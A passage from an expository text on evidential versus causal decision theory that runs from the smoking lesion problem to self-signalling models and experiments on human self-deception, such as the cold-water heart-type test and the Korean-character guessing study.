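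The blog post also describes a case that depends entirely on Susan not knowing her own desires. The gene gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. Susan doesn't have the gene, and she cares far more about her health than about smoking, but she knows neither of these things. She believes that everyone with the gene smokes, and that doing so is rational given what they want. Abstaining would therefore be excellent news, because it would show that she lacks the gene, and under EDT she should abstain given her actual values.

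The post expresses some doubt that this case is coherent, because it requires Susan to think she might be someone who would die for a cigarette without knowing this about herself. A lifelong smoker could hardly be in that position, but someone who has never been tempted might be.

Ahmed remarks that if Susan can sense whether she has a tickle, she is not really facing a smoking lesion problem, and Neal agrees that such a case cannot show which theory is correct. The causalist therefore cannot use it as a counterexample to EDT, but the evidentialist has dealt only with a case in which Susan's choice is no evidence of whether she has the gene. If she has no tickle to notice, or cannot interpret it well enough, she should still abstain under EDT.

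### Thinking until the evidence runs out

Susan might not know what she wants when she starts thinking about whether to smoke, and might find out as she thinks. Ahmed suggests that she would learn about her desire by deciding to smoke. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* objects that she would learn about it too late. Until she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news, and once she is certain, abstaining has a probability of zero and no longer has a news value.

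Brian Skyrms studied the process in more detail. In his model, Susan becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher news value. As she becomes surer that she will smoke, or that she won't, she also learns about her reasons, and the gap between her two estimates of the lesion shrinks. Suppose she starts undecided, with estimates of 53 and 5 per cent. She leans towards abstaining, and the gap narrows. When it reaches 10 points, the two acts have equal news value and she stops, almost resolved to abstain. If she had started nearly certain that she would smoke, she would have ended up certain of it. An evidentialist who thinks carefully therefore need not come to agree with CDT.

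Huttegger thinks that Skyrms makes Susan stop deliberating too soon. Being sure what she will do is different from knowing her reasons, and she has no cause to stop while she could still learn something from her act. In Huttegger's model, the two estimates keep moving towards each other for as long as they differ, however inclined she is to smoke. She may lean towards abstaining at first, but once the gap falls below 10 points, smoking becomes the better act, and she ends up certain that she will smoke, wherever she began. Huttegger works this out for Newcomb's problem, but the reasoning carries over to Susan.

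The model assumes that thinking closes the gap, but Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. He expects it to for people who act with *integrity*, meaning that they choose only on the basis of their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept. If Susan suspects that something she can't discover by thinking also influences her, the gap may stay open and she may abstain. With the values above, a gap under 10 points is small enough for her to smoke.

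Huttegger thinks someone without integrity is in trouble whichever theory she follows. A causalist in Susan's position would smoke, but she too would have to admit that her reasons might not be what made her smoke. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make the two theories recommend the same act. Khan shows that even when the agent has integrity, Huttegger's method does not reliably reconcile the theories in unstable decisions, where leaning towards one act makes the other look better.

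### Can a free act be evidence of its own causes?

The philosopher Huw Price argues more directly for the same advice. He holds that someone deciding freely should not treat her act as evidence of its own causes. The statistics describe people who smoked for whatever reasons they had, and the lesion influenced them through those reasons. Susan has not yet settled on her reasons, and if she decides by weighing the statistics, she reaches her choice differently than they did. She then has no obvious reason to expect the same correlation to hold for her choice.

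Ahmed has an argument in a similar spirit, which *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reconstructs. Suppose Susan knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Abstaining would then tell her only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So smoking was not worse news after all, contrary to what she supposedly knew. (The woman who does not know her own desires escapes this argument, because she does not know whether smoking is bad news for her.)

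Huttegger connects Price's view with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". Ramsey meant this to apply only while we are choosing. He allowed that other people can treat our choices as signs of the past, and that we can do so ourselves later.

The evidentialist's point about total evidence makes that restriction hard to defend on its own. If Susan will put her chance of having the lesion at 53 per cent after she smokes, it is odd for her to ignore that figure beforehand. A defender of Price could answer that she will then also remember why she smoked. The figure comes from people with all sorts of reasons, so it need not apply to her if she smoked because smoking is harmless. But this answer relies on her knowledge of her reasons to do the screening off, as Eells's argument does, so someone who doesn't know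 her own reasons cannot use it.

A choice can be free and still be evidence of the chooser's type. In the Calvinist's theology, election influences people through their free choices, so those choices are evidence of election. A lesion that worked through free choices would likewise make them evidence of the lesion. Huttegger's claim is therefore more modest than Price's. He says only that acts are not evidence of the past for the person choosing when she acts with integrity and her thinking has gone far enough.

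Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A to achieve B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A to achieve B. They note that CDT, as usually understood, takes causation to come first. If rationality comes first, CDT and EDT can hardly conflict, because any outcome Susan could rationally smoke or abstain to achieve would be an effect of her choice. Price therefore claims that someone who really believed that a past state depended evidentially on her choice would also have to believe that it depended causally on that choice. That would make the troublesome form of the smoking lesion problem impossible to describe. Most people seem to have no trouble understanding the description, which is some evidence against Price.

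### A computer best left alone

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes the tickle defence in statistical terms. A *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. The lesion is a confounder of smoking and cancer. Comparing smokers and abstainers who are alike in whether they have the lesion removes the misleading correlation. So does comparing those who are alike in whether they have the craving, since the lesion influences smoking through the craving. Vassend thinks that sophisticated evidentialists imitate CDT by conditioning on confounders in this way, and he offers a case in which there is no confounder to condition on.

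Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should clearly leave it alone, and Vassend thinks you can work this out without exact probabilities. You only need to know that leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work, and that any attempt to repair it will make it less likely to work.

A defender of EDT cannot accept both claims if they define "change" and "less likely" in terms of conditional probability. Vassend's simplest model is a machine with two parts. The first takes either of two settings, with about even odds, and the second nearly always adjusts to match it. The machine works only if the two match. Suppose the chance of a match is 95 per cent when no one interferes. Forcing the second part into a fixed position breaks its link with the first, and the chance of a match falls to 50 per cent.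 Your overall probability that the machine will work is a weighted average of its probability given each thing you might do, so it is below 95 per cent unless you are certain not to interfere. If you are equally likely to do nothing, to force the part one way or to force it the other, the overall probability is 65 per cent, and doing nothing *raises* it to 95.

The correlation has no common cause, so there is no confounder to hold fixed. CDT avoids the difficulty because it starts from how the machine behaves undisturbed and treats doing nothing as leaving that behaviour unchanged. Both claims are true on that understanding.

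Yet EDT still gives the right advice, which is to leave the computer alone, because 95 per cent is better than 50. Vassend anticipates this reply, but objects that a decision theory should also capture the reasoning that leads to the advice. He finds it strange that going to the cinema instead of meddling should make you more confident that the computer will work. It is less strange if you had been wondering whether you would meddle, since going to the cinema settles that you won't. The example seems to show that evidentialists must describe inaction differently, which is a smaller problem than telling Susan to abstain.

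Vassend's more damaging point is that an evidentialist who can choose any conditional probabilities she likes can declare that smoking makes the lesion no likelier, and EDT will then agree with CDT about everything. *Egan and Agents* proposes something close to this. Its test holds fixed the feature that correlates with the act, here the lesion. Smoking is then better whether or not Susan has the lesion, so on this view EDT would mislead her, and she should replace her real conditional probabilities with fictional ones that are equal for both acts. This gives the right result even for someone who feels no craving, but Susan would no longer be deciding by what her act is evidence of. The tickle defence avoids this fault because its 69 per cent comes from ordinary conditioning on something Susan has noticed.

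### If everyone followed the same theory

Sjölander asks which theory would do best if a whole population followed it. He models the lesion problem with four equations, in which the things on the right cause the thing on the left:

lesion := f(other causes of the lesion)

smoking := f(lesion, other causes of smoking)

cancer := f(lesion, smoking, other causes of cancer)

utility := f(smoking, cancer, other causes of utility)

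The functions can take any form, and in Susan's case the equation for cancer gives the same result whether or not she smokes. The "other causes" vary independently of each other, and an agent is one combination of them. An intervention replaces the equation for smoking with a fixed value. Sjölander then adds the decision theory a person follows and their beliefs about the situation as two more causes of smoking.

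This addition helps the evidentialist. If a person strictly follows EDT or CDT, the theory and her beliefs determine what she does. If the lesion affects neither the theory she follows nor her beliefs, it cannot affect her actions. Sjölander notes that the lesion can then influence smoking only among people who follow neither theory. A committed evidentialist who knew this would have no reason to treat her own smoking as a sign of the lesion.

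Sjölander measures a theory by the average utility that would result if his policy-maker got everyone to follow it. As in his proof about personal decision theory, he assumes that people's beliefs are correct and that a theory affects them only through their acts. The second assumption could fail if something, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, responded to the theory itself. Under EDT, everyone consults the same population averages and therefore acts the same way. This is also true under CDT. Since CDT selects the act that would have the best average result if everyone did it, it must do at least as well as EDT.

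With Susan's figures, 20 per cent of people have the lesion whatever policy they follow. Average utility is −10 if everyone follows CDT and smokes, and −20 if everyone follows EDT and abstains. In the original population, however, smokers average −43 and abstainers −5. Abstainers do better there because fewer of them have the lesion, but a policy of abstaining would not reduce the number of lesions. Personal decision theory does no better than CDT in this example because everyone enjoys smoking and it harms no one.

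An evidentialist can object that Sjölander judges theories by what would happen if someone imposed them, which is a causal question, so it is unsurprising that CDT beats EDT. The evidentialists in his comparison also rely on frequencies from the original population, where the lesion influenced who smoked. An evidentialist who knew that the policy was in force, and that the lesion affected neither her theory nor her beliefs, would know that her choice was no evidence of whether she had the lesion. She would smoke too, and if everyone reasoned as she did, the average under EDT would also be −10.

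## The former smoker and the one cigarette

A former smoker badly wants a cigarette. One cigarette will do almost nothing to her health, yet she feels that a lot depends on refusing it. John Monterosso and George Ainslie, two researchers on impulse control whom Prelec quotes, imagine an angel who whispers her future to her. If the angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing seems pointless. If the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, the cigarette seems harmless. She would have little reason to refuse in either case, so she seems to have little reason to refuse even when she doesn't know which future is hers.

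Monterosso and Ainslie do not conclude that the former smoker should smoke. They think that refusing is worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt, and that her choice then matters as a *precedent*. Calling it a precedent could mean that the cigarette is a sign of a future already settled, as election was for the Calvinist, or that it helps bring that future about by changing what she later believes about herself.

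### Desire, self-image and good news

Prelec takes the cigarette as a sign. He developed his model of self-signalling with Ronit Bodner, whose doctoral thesis, *Self-knowledge and the diagnostic value of one's actions* (1996), he supervised. For the smoker, the model contains:

- her type, θ, which is either that she will never smoke again or that she will go on smoking
- her *self-image*, p(θ), which is the probability she gives to each type
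- the outcome utility of an act, u(x, θ), which can depend on her type
- the value to her of finding out her type, V(θ)

An act x changes her self-image from p(θ) to p(θ | x), and the change has a value of its own:

diagnostic utility of x = the sum, over every θ, of V(θ) × (p(θ | x) − p(θ))

total utility of x = u(x, θ) + λ × diagnostic utility of x

The number λ is the weight she gives to news about herself. She chooses the act with the highest total utility.

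The outcome utility in this formula depends on her actual type, which she does not know. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) therefore divides the person into two parts. One part selects the act and responds to the real strength of the desire, while the conscious mind learns about the desire only from the act. In Prelec's version of the story, the hand that might reach for the cigarette has heard the angel and the conscious mind has not. If she could sense the strength of her desire beforehand, that feeling would be a tickle, and she would learn nothing more from the act.

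Prelec supposes that learning she will never smoke again is worth 2 to her. Her desire for this one cigarette is worth 1 if she will never smoke again and 3 if she will go on smoking, perhaps because a chronic appetite lies behind both the desire and the future smoking. Take λ to be 1, and suppose she expects that smoking would show she will go on and that abstaining would show she will not. (The table leaves out the value of her present self-image, which is the same for both acts.)

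| Her type | Total utility of smoking | Total utility of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Will never smoke again | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Will go on smoking | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The first type abstains and the second smokes, so each act reveals what she expected it to. Prelec requires this consistency, which he calls an *equilibrium*. The acts must be the best ones given what she infers from them, and her inferences must be right given how each type acts. He concludes that she will smoke this cigarette if and only if she will go on smoking.

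His conclusion needs one more condition. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent confident that she will never smoke again, and both types would take the cigarette. She then learns nothing about her type from smoking, and she keeps a self-image worth 1.6. If she is the type who will never smoke again, smoking gives her 1 + 1.6, or 2.6, and abstaining gives her at most 2. The other type gains even more from smoking. This is an equilibrium too, and a similar one exists whenever her starting confidence is above one half, so in the model a confident former smoker can be right to treat one cigarette as no evidence about her type.

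An evidentialist would calculate differently, because if only those who will go on smoking take the cigarette, taking it is also a sign that the former smoker wants it badly and will enjoy it. Smoking has a news value of 3 and abstaining 2, so EDT recommends smoking. Prelec's smoker treats the act as evidence about her future but not about how much she will enjoy the cigarette, and her enjoyment affects the choice only through its actual strength. Bovens accepts that one cigarette has positive outcome utility and negative diagnostic utility, but this alone does not settle what she should do.

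### Giving oneself credit

If the smoker abstains partly to get good news about herself, how good can that news be? Prelec and Bodner describe two ways she might interpret what she does.

Under *face-value interpretation*, she ignores her wish for good news, assumes that she chose the act with the highest outcome utility, and gives herself full credit for a good act. Under *true interpretation*, she knows that she acts on total utility, so she gives herself less credit for a good act. Someone who gives 25 cents to charity might take the gift at face value as proof of altruism. But a person with no concern for the poor could also give 25 cents for the pleasure of feeling generous, so under true interpretation the gift is very weak evidence of altruism.

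A small change to the smoker's numbers shows how the two rules differ. Suppose that good news is worth 10, and that she finds the cigarette slightly unpleasant (−1) if she will never smoke again. If she will go on smoking, her desire for it is still 3. She starts with even odds between the two.

Under the face-value rule, she takes abstaining as proof that she will never smoke again, and smoking as proof that she will. If she is the type who will go on smoking, she still abstains, because the good news is worth 10 to her and the cigarette only 3. The other type abstains too. Both types end up certain that they have quit for good, and half of these people are wrong. Prelec and Bodner call this pattern "normal self-deception". Failing to notice that the wish for good news affected the choice is enough to produce it, without any deliberate lie.

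Under true interpretation, she realises that both types would abstain, so abstaining tells her nothing about her type. Her self-image stays at even odds, which are worth 5. Smoking would still count against her. Neither type is expected to smoke, so she has to decide what an unexpected cigarette would mean, and she would reasonably attribute it to the type that loses less by smoking, the one that will go on smoking. Her self-image would then be worth nothing. Since the loss of 5 is more than 3, she abstains, even though abstaining doesn't make her more confident.

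Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, find the same asymmetry in what people say about themselves. They describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years of work who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend told her that she never would, she threw her drink in his face. She may have believed her announcement, or she may have known she was not on track and still been unable to say so. "I will not finish on time" would be entirely credible to her, whereas "I will finish on time" might reassure her very little and only preserve her uncertainty.

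They also work out when such a statement becomes compulsory. Suppose a person has made a guess with even odds of being right, and must then report whether it looks right. Let *a* be the reward for a correct guess and *c* the reward for a correct report. Under true interpretation, she will always report that the guess looks right if λ is greater than 2*c*/*a*. She will do so even if she is sure deep down it was wrong, and her conscious belief will stay at even odds after the report.

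The pressure on the smoker also depends on her starting confidence, because someone who already thinks badly of herself has less to lose from a lapse. If she had given herself only a 20 per cent chance of never smoking again, her self-image would have been worth 2. Her desire for the cigarette is greater than that if she is going to go on smoking, so the prospect of losing her self-image would not always stop her.

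Prelec thinks that face-value interpretation probably describes people better, but that a normative analysis needs the rational rule, true interpretation. Much psychological research finds that people think too well of themselves, which fits face-value interpretation. Rigid personal standards fit true interpretation better. When ordinary good behaviour no longer distinguishes the types, people who want to see themselves as the better type have to behave better still, and Prelec and Bodner expect them to end up with rules containing words like "always" and "never". They compare such a person to a compulsive hand-washer, who would take not washing as proof that her hands are dirty, even though washing doesn't prove them clean.

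### A bad character or a bad future

A stricter standard changes what a lapse means, in a way that depends on what the person is worried about. Prelec and Bodner imagine two men, Tom and Harry, each tempted by a casual sexual encounter. Tom does not want to be the kind of man who enjoys such encounters. Harry does not mind what kind of man he is, but he wants them to be rare in future.

The temptation is the sum of two amounts that neither man can observe separately: a permanent inclination and the attraction of this particular occasion. Each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A man indulges if the total exceeds his threshold, so a higher threshold means a stricter standard. The model gives these estimates after a single choice:

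| Threshold | Tom's estimate of his inclination, if he abstains / indulges | Harry's chance of indulging on a similar occasion, if he abstains / indulges now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 / 0.55 | 67% / 90% |
| 1 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 33% / 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.45 / 0.83 | 10% / 33% |

As the threshold rises, both of Tom's estimates get worse. With a threshold of 1.5, nearly every man would abstain, so abstaining is little evidence of a weak inclination, and only a man with a strong inclination would be likely to indulge. Both of Harry's estimates improve, because a man with a high threshold will seldom indulge even if his inclination is strong. At any of these thresholds, though, abstaining is better news than indulging for both men, so the wish for good news raises each man's threshold above what it would otherwise be.

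The former smoker could resemble either man. She may hate the thought of being weak, or she may only want to stay off cigarettes. The model may also explain why she might find it easier to resolve to refuse a cigarette than to actually refuse it. If she has a 50% chance of being offered a cigarette tomorrow, the pleasure of smoking it counts for half as much tonight, but she gets the full pleasure of having made a good resolution immediately. Once someone offers her the cigarette, the pleasure of smoking it counts in full.

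Wanting good news about oneself does not always lead to the sensible choice. Prelec and Bodner mention a lonely man who puts off joining a dating service because he would take joining as a sign that he cannot find a partner in the usual way. They also admit that their model leaves out the struggle of resisting temptation. In the model, a person who wants good news strongly enough does the right thing without strain, which is not how most people describe giving up smoking.

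Harry cares about his future conduct, but abstaining today does not improve it, because Prelec and Bodner assume that his inclination is fixed and that he forgets each choice before he faces the next. If he remembered his lapses, they could affect what he did later.

### How a lapse can change what comes after

Ainslie compares a person's successive states of mind to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down but both do better if neither does. The smoker wants to have one cigarette now and be strict with herself from tomorrow. Tomorrow she will want the same arrangement, starting a day later. She can escape this only if she treats her present choice as a prediction of her later ones, so that giving in once puts the whole series of abstentions at risk. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) quote his description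 of personal rules as "promises to cooperate with the individual's own subsequent motivational states".

Bénabou and Tirole think Ainslie does not clearly explain why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. They answer that people do not know how strong their willpower is and cannot accurately remember past cravings, so they judge their willpower by their past actions. A person who remembers a lapse may therefore conclude that there is no point in trying.

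Their model covers two days, which could be a Saturday and a Sunday. Each morning the smoker either smokes freely or tries to abstain. If she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon and either gives in or holds out. The following figures satisfy the model's conditions:

| What she does that day | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Smokes from the morning on | 17 |
| Tries, but gives in in the afternoon | 30 |
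| Tries and holds out | 60, minus 20 for the craving |

She gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the morning, the 17 from smoking at once feels like 34. In the afternoon, the craving feels like 40 if she is weak-willed and like 20 if she is strong-willed. Her type is her willpower, which nothing she does this weekend will change. She starts with even odds of being strong-willed.

Sunday is simpler, because no later day depends on it. In the afternoon, a strong-willed smoker compares 60 − 20 = 40 with 30 and holds out, while a weak-willed one compares 60 − 40 = 20 with 30 and gives in. So in the morning, trying is worth 40 to her if she is strong-willed and 30 if she is weak-willed. Smoking at once feels worth 34, so she tries only if she thinks she is more than 40 per cent likely to be strong-willed.

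Suppose it is Saturday afternoon and she is weak-willed. Considering Saturday alone, giving in is worth 30 to her and holding out is worth 20. But if she gives in, she will remember it on Sunday morning, conclude that she is weak-willed and smoke all day. Sunday will then be worth 17 to her instead of 30. She would lose 13 on Sunday to gain 10 on Saturday, so she holds out.

A strong-willed smoker would also have held out, so on Sunday her odds of being strong-willed are still even. As under true interpretation, her good behaviour has not improved her self-image, but it has kept her confident enough to try again. Trying is better for her even though she gives in on Sunday afternoon.

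This works only if she remembers the lapse. If the chance of remembering it fell below about 77 per cent, the expected loss would be less than 10, and she would give in on Saturday. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect people to control themselves better if they keep records or adopt clear rules that make lapses hard to overlook. She must also forget exactly how the craving felt. Otherwise she would know on Sunday that she was weak-willed even if she had held out, so holding out would have protected nothing. They cite evidence that people recall pain, hunger and craving poorly once these have passed.

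In the model, outside control can also keep her from learning whether she is strong-willed. Suppose she initially gives herself only a 30 per cent chance of being so. If her family locks up the cigarettes on Saturday, she abstains but learns nothing, and she will not try on Sunday. If she is free to smoke and holds out, her confidence may rise enough for her to try again. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that strict parents can similarly prevent children from learning to trust themselves. They also show that fear of appearing weak to oneself can go too far, producing misers, workaholics and people who starve themselves.

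Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello to support the idea that people link their choices. The participants had preferred a smaller sum of money today to a larger one in six days. When told that they would face the same choice on four later dates and could choose differently each time, 33 per cent switched to the larger sum. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, the figure rose to 46 per cent, though the increase was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. Those who switched may have thought that impatience now would make them impatient later, or only that it would be a sign of later impatience. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, and Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether personal rules work through self-reputation.

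### What a causalist can accept

A causalist can accept all of the smoker's reasoning on Saturday. Giving in would leave a memory that causes her to lose confidence, and this would cause her to smoke on Sunday. On Sunday she treats the lapse as evidence of weak willpower, but causalists don't object to learning from past acts. On Saturday she only has to foresee that she will draw this conclusion and count the results among the effects of giving in. She can keep the same estimate of her willpower whether she is considering giving in or abstaining.

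The causalist can therefore also reject the argument that the former smoker has little reason to refuse the cigarette because she would have little reason in either of the angel's two cases. In ordinary life, her future smoking depends partly on what she does now, so treating it as fixed repeats the mistake of the student who did not study for her exam. Whether she will go on smoking is usually not a type in the sense that matters here, though her willpower may be.

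Diagnostic utility is harder to classify. Prelec and Bodner describe it as the pleasure or pain of learning something about oneself. If the smoker would feel that pain after giving in, a causalist can count it, as Bovens counted the Calvinist's fear of hell. But suppose the 2 in Prelec's example stands for the years of good health she will have if she never smokes again, and that her future is fixed, as in the angel's story. A causalist then cannot count those years in favour of refusing, because smoking this cigarette would not change whether she has them.

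The difference would be clearest if she were about to leave for a place with no tobacco. On her last evening she has no later choices to protect, and in Bénabou and Tirole's model a weak-willed smoker then gives in. If she is like Harry, who cared only about his future conduct, she has nothing left to worry about, but if she is like Tom, she may still refuse, because smoking would be a sign of a weakness she doesn't want to have. A causalist will let her count the discomfort of learning that she is weak as a reason not to smoke, but not the weakness itself, because she is equally weak whether she smokes or not.

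## The cold-water test that people adjusted in their own favour

Someone might give up the pleasure of a last cigarette only because smoking it would be a bad sign about herself. The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) whether people would also put up with pain to get a good sign about themselves.

### Two types of heart

Thirty-eight students took part in what they believed was a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each first held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became intolerable, which took only 30 or 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). They then pedalled an exercise bike, heard a short lecture about life expectancy, and put their arms back in the water.

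In the lecture, the experimenters falsely told the students that everyone has one of two types of heart, and that people with a Type I heart have poorer health, more heart disease and shorter lives than people with a Type II heart. They showed charts of how long people of each type supposedly live. They also claimed that exercise changes how well people tolerate cold, and that the change depends on heart type. Half of the students heard that people with a Type II heart tolerate cold better after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate it worse.

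The experimenters gave the two groups opposite instructions to separate the wish for good news from everything else that might affect a second attempt. The students who thought that lasting longer was a good sign kept their arms in the water longer than before, and those who thought it was a bad sign took them out sooner. Practice or tiredness should have affected both groups in the same way. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec report that a majority shifted in the favourable direction and describe them as in effect "cheating on their own diagnosis". As the students understood it, the heart condition was inborn, so nothing they did in the water could change it.

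Afterwards the experimenters asked each student whether they had deliberately changed how long they kept their arm in the water. Twenty-nine denied it and nine admitted it, though many of the nine also claimed that the water had changed temperature. About 60 per cent of those who denied it said they thought they had the healthy type of heart, compared with about 20 per cent of those who admitted it.

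PsyBlog concludes that the deniers had deceived themselves, while most of the admitters had not. But there were only nine admitters, so the 20 per cent who were optimistic amount to about two people. If three more had been optimistic, the two groups would have looked almost the same. The pessimism may also have come first. A student who had already concluded that her heart was bad no longer had a favourable conclusion to protect, so she would have had little to lose by admitting that she had tried to influence the test.

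### What a faked sign is worth

The students produced the result they took as a sign of a healthy heart, and this seems to have reassured mainly those who did not think they had done so deliberately. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with a healthy heart can keep their arm in cold water longer after exercise than before, and 30 per cent of people with an unhealthy heart can. A student starts with a 50 per cent chance of having a healthy heart. If she takes her arm out exactly when the pain becomes intolerable, lasting longer than before raises that chance to 70 per cent, and failing to do so lowers it to 30 per cent.

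Now suppose that students want the good sign, and that half of those who would not otherwise have lasted longer hold on until they do, whichever heart they have. Then 85 per cent of the healthy and 65 per cent of the unhealthy last longer:

P(healthy | longer) = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or about 0.57

P(healthy | not longer) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.3

Lasting longer is now much less encouraging, but failing to do so is as discouraging as ever. If nearly everyone held on, lasting longer would leave her close to even odds, while failing to would still leave her at 30 per cent. The student who could not bring herself to say that she would never finish her dissertation faced the same asymmetry.

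The rule of thumb is that people should not do what they would be less likely to do in the desirable world. A student who knows only whether she lasted longer would still follow it by holding on, because healthy people last longer more often even after all the cheating. But if she notices that the pain became intolerable at 30 seconds and that she held on until 40, only the 30 seconds are evidence about her heart. Her natural limit screens off the extra ten seconds, just as Susan's craving screened off her smoking, provided that people with healthy hearts are no more willing than others to hold on past their limit. A student who doesn't notice her limit will attribute all 40 seconds to her heart.

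### Vague feedback and denied effort

In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), the psychologists Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer describe the mistake in terms of intervention. A student who deliberately holds on has set her own score, so she should not read it as she would read someone else's. Hagmayer and Sloman had argued earlier that people usually treat their own choices as interventions, as a causalist would. According to Sloman and colleagues, in one kind of self-deception people intervene but choose to see what they did as something they merely observed.

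They expected this to be possible only when the circumstances leave some room for interpretation, and they tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. They told participants to go as quickly as they could, and that going fast was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Anyone who slowed down because speed was supposedly a sign of low intelligence was therefore disobeying a plain instruction to get a better sign. They gave some participants precise values as feedback on their performance and others only vague descriptions.

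Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback was vague, and it made no difference how diagnostic the feedback was. This fits the cold-water test, in which a student judged for herself when the pain had become intolerable. It also suggests a limit on self-signalling outside the laboratory. A former smoker who counts her cigarettes can't fool herself as easily as one who only remembers having been fairly good lately.

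Vagueness lets people misjudge how much they influenced the result. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) studied this misjudgement directly in *Effort denial in self-deception*. On their theory, a person divides her belief between two explanations of an act, that she freely chose it or that something outside her conscious control made her do it. Only the second explanation makes the act a sign of a hidden trait, and she can shift belief towards it when she likes what the act would show.

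Suppose, for illustration, that lasting longer would mean a 70 per cent chance of a healthy heart if it was beyond the student's control, and a 50 per cent chance if she chose it. If she is 80 per cent confident that it was beyond her control, her overall chance of a healthy heart is 66 per cent. If she is only 20 per cent confident, it is 54 per cent. She can therefore reassure herself without believing anything outrageous, by being a little too sure that she wasn't trying.

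The first of Fernbach and colleagues' two experiments was close to the cold-water test. They told women that pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. The women changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but their ratings of their own effort moved in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, where participants searched for hidden pictures in a task that supposedly measured self-control. The change in pain tolerance therefore does not depend on the story about hearts. Unlike the original question about intention, the effort ratings also show that people did more than fail to mention that they were trying; they described their effort in a way that made the sign look more genuine than it was.

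A more recent paper, *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, looked at how long this sort of belief lasts. In one of its experiments, people who had answer hints cheated on a first test and came to think well of their performance. They kept deceiving themselves through the next three tests if they received no feedback or only ambiguous negative feedback, although the ambiguous feedback weakened the effect. Those who received real negative feedback after the second test were no longer deceiving themselves by the third.

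### Guessing the gender of a Korean character

The students in the cold-water test lost no money by deceiving themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to know whether people would give up money for good news, and whether the amount at stake would change how often they did.

Eighty-five Princeton students, none of whom could read Korean, saw 100 Korean characters. They had to classify each one as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and say how confident they were. The correct answer was whatever most members of an earlier group had chosen, and each correct answer earned two cents. The students never found out which of their answers were correct.

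In the second phase, the same characters came up in a different order. Students guessed whether each one would be male-like or female-like before it appeared, then classified it again after seeing it. They earned two cents for a correct guess and two cents for a correct classification. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female had to choose between admitting her guess was wrong and deciding the character looked male after all. Calling it male could not make the guess correct and would probably cost her the two cents for classifying it.

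There was also a bonus of $40 for the top three students. One group competed for it on the accuracy of their classifications, and the other on the accuracy of their guesses, which was pure luck. The second group had more reason to want their guesses to look right. The results were:

| What the student did | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer all three times | 42.2% | 43.8% |
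| Changed the original classification to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Changed the original classification, although the guess had matched it | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Kept the original classification and admitted that the guess was wrong | 27.8% | 24.3% |

As a baseline, the third row shows how often students changed their minds when doing so made their guess look wrong. Both groups changed their minds more often when it made their guess look right. Overall, they changed their classifications about equally often (30 per cent of the time with the bonus for classifying and 32 per cent with the bonus for guessing). But 73 per cent of the changes favoured the guess when the bonus was for guessing, compared with 61 per cent when it was for classifying. The effect of the bonus needs an explanation beyond the possibility that a guess might bias what people see even if they don't care whether it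 was right.

Thirty-five students showed no significant bias, 20 showed a moderate one and 30 a strong one. The strongly biased students had been the most accurate in the first phase, with 66.2 per cent correct, so they were not simply careless. In the second phase their accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent. At two cents an answer, the drop cost each of them about seven cents, a real loss but too small to show how much people would sacrifice for good news.

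The moderately biased students were more confident after an answer that confirmed their guess than they had been about the same character in the first phase. The strongly biased students gained no confidence from confirming their guesses but lost some when they admitted a wrong one. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec estimate that the benefit was greatest for students who confirmed about 65 per cent of their guesses. A student who confirms 80 per cent of her guesses about characters she hasn't seen can hardly believe she is that good at guessing. She might keep confirming them anyway, because anything less would rule out winning the bonus.

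The self-signalling model predicts one of these patterns when people take their own signs at face value and the other when they allow for the wish behind them. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred awareness from how often students confirmed their guesses rather than measuring it directly, so the experiment is weaker evidence for their explanation of the difference in confidence than for the effect of the bonus.

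### Did the deniers know?

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the 29 deniers believed they had not tried to change their tolerance but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. This follows a definition of self-deception by the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who modelled it on one person hiding the truth from another, except that the deceiver and the victim are the same person.

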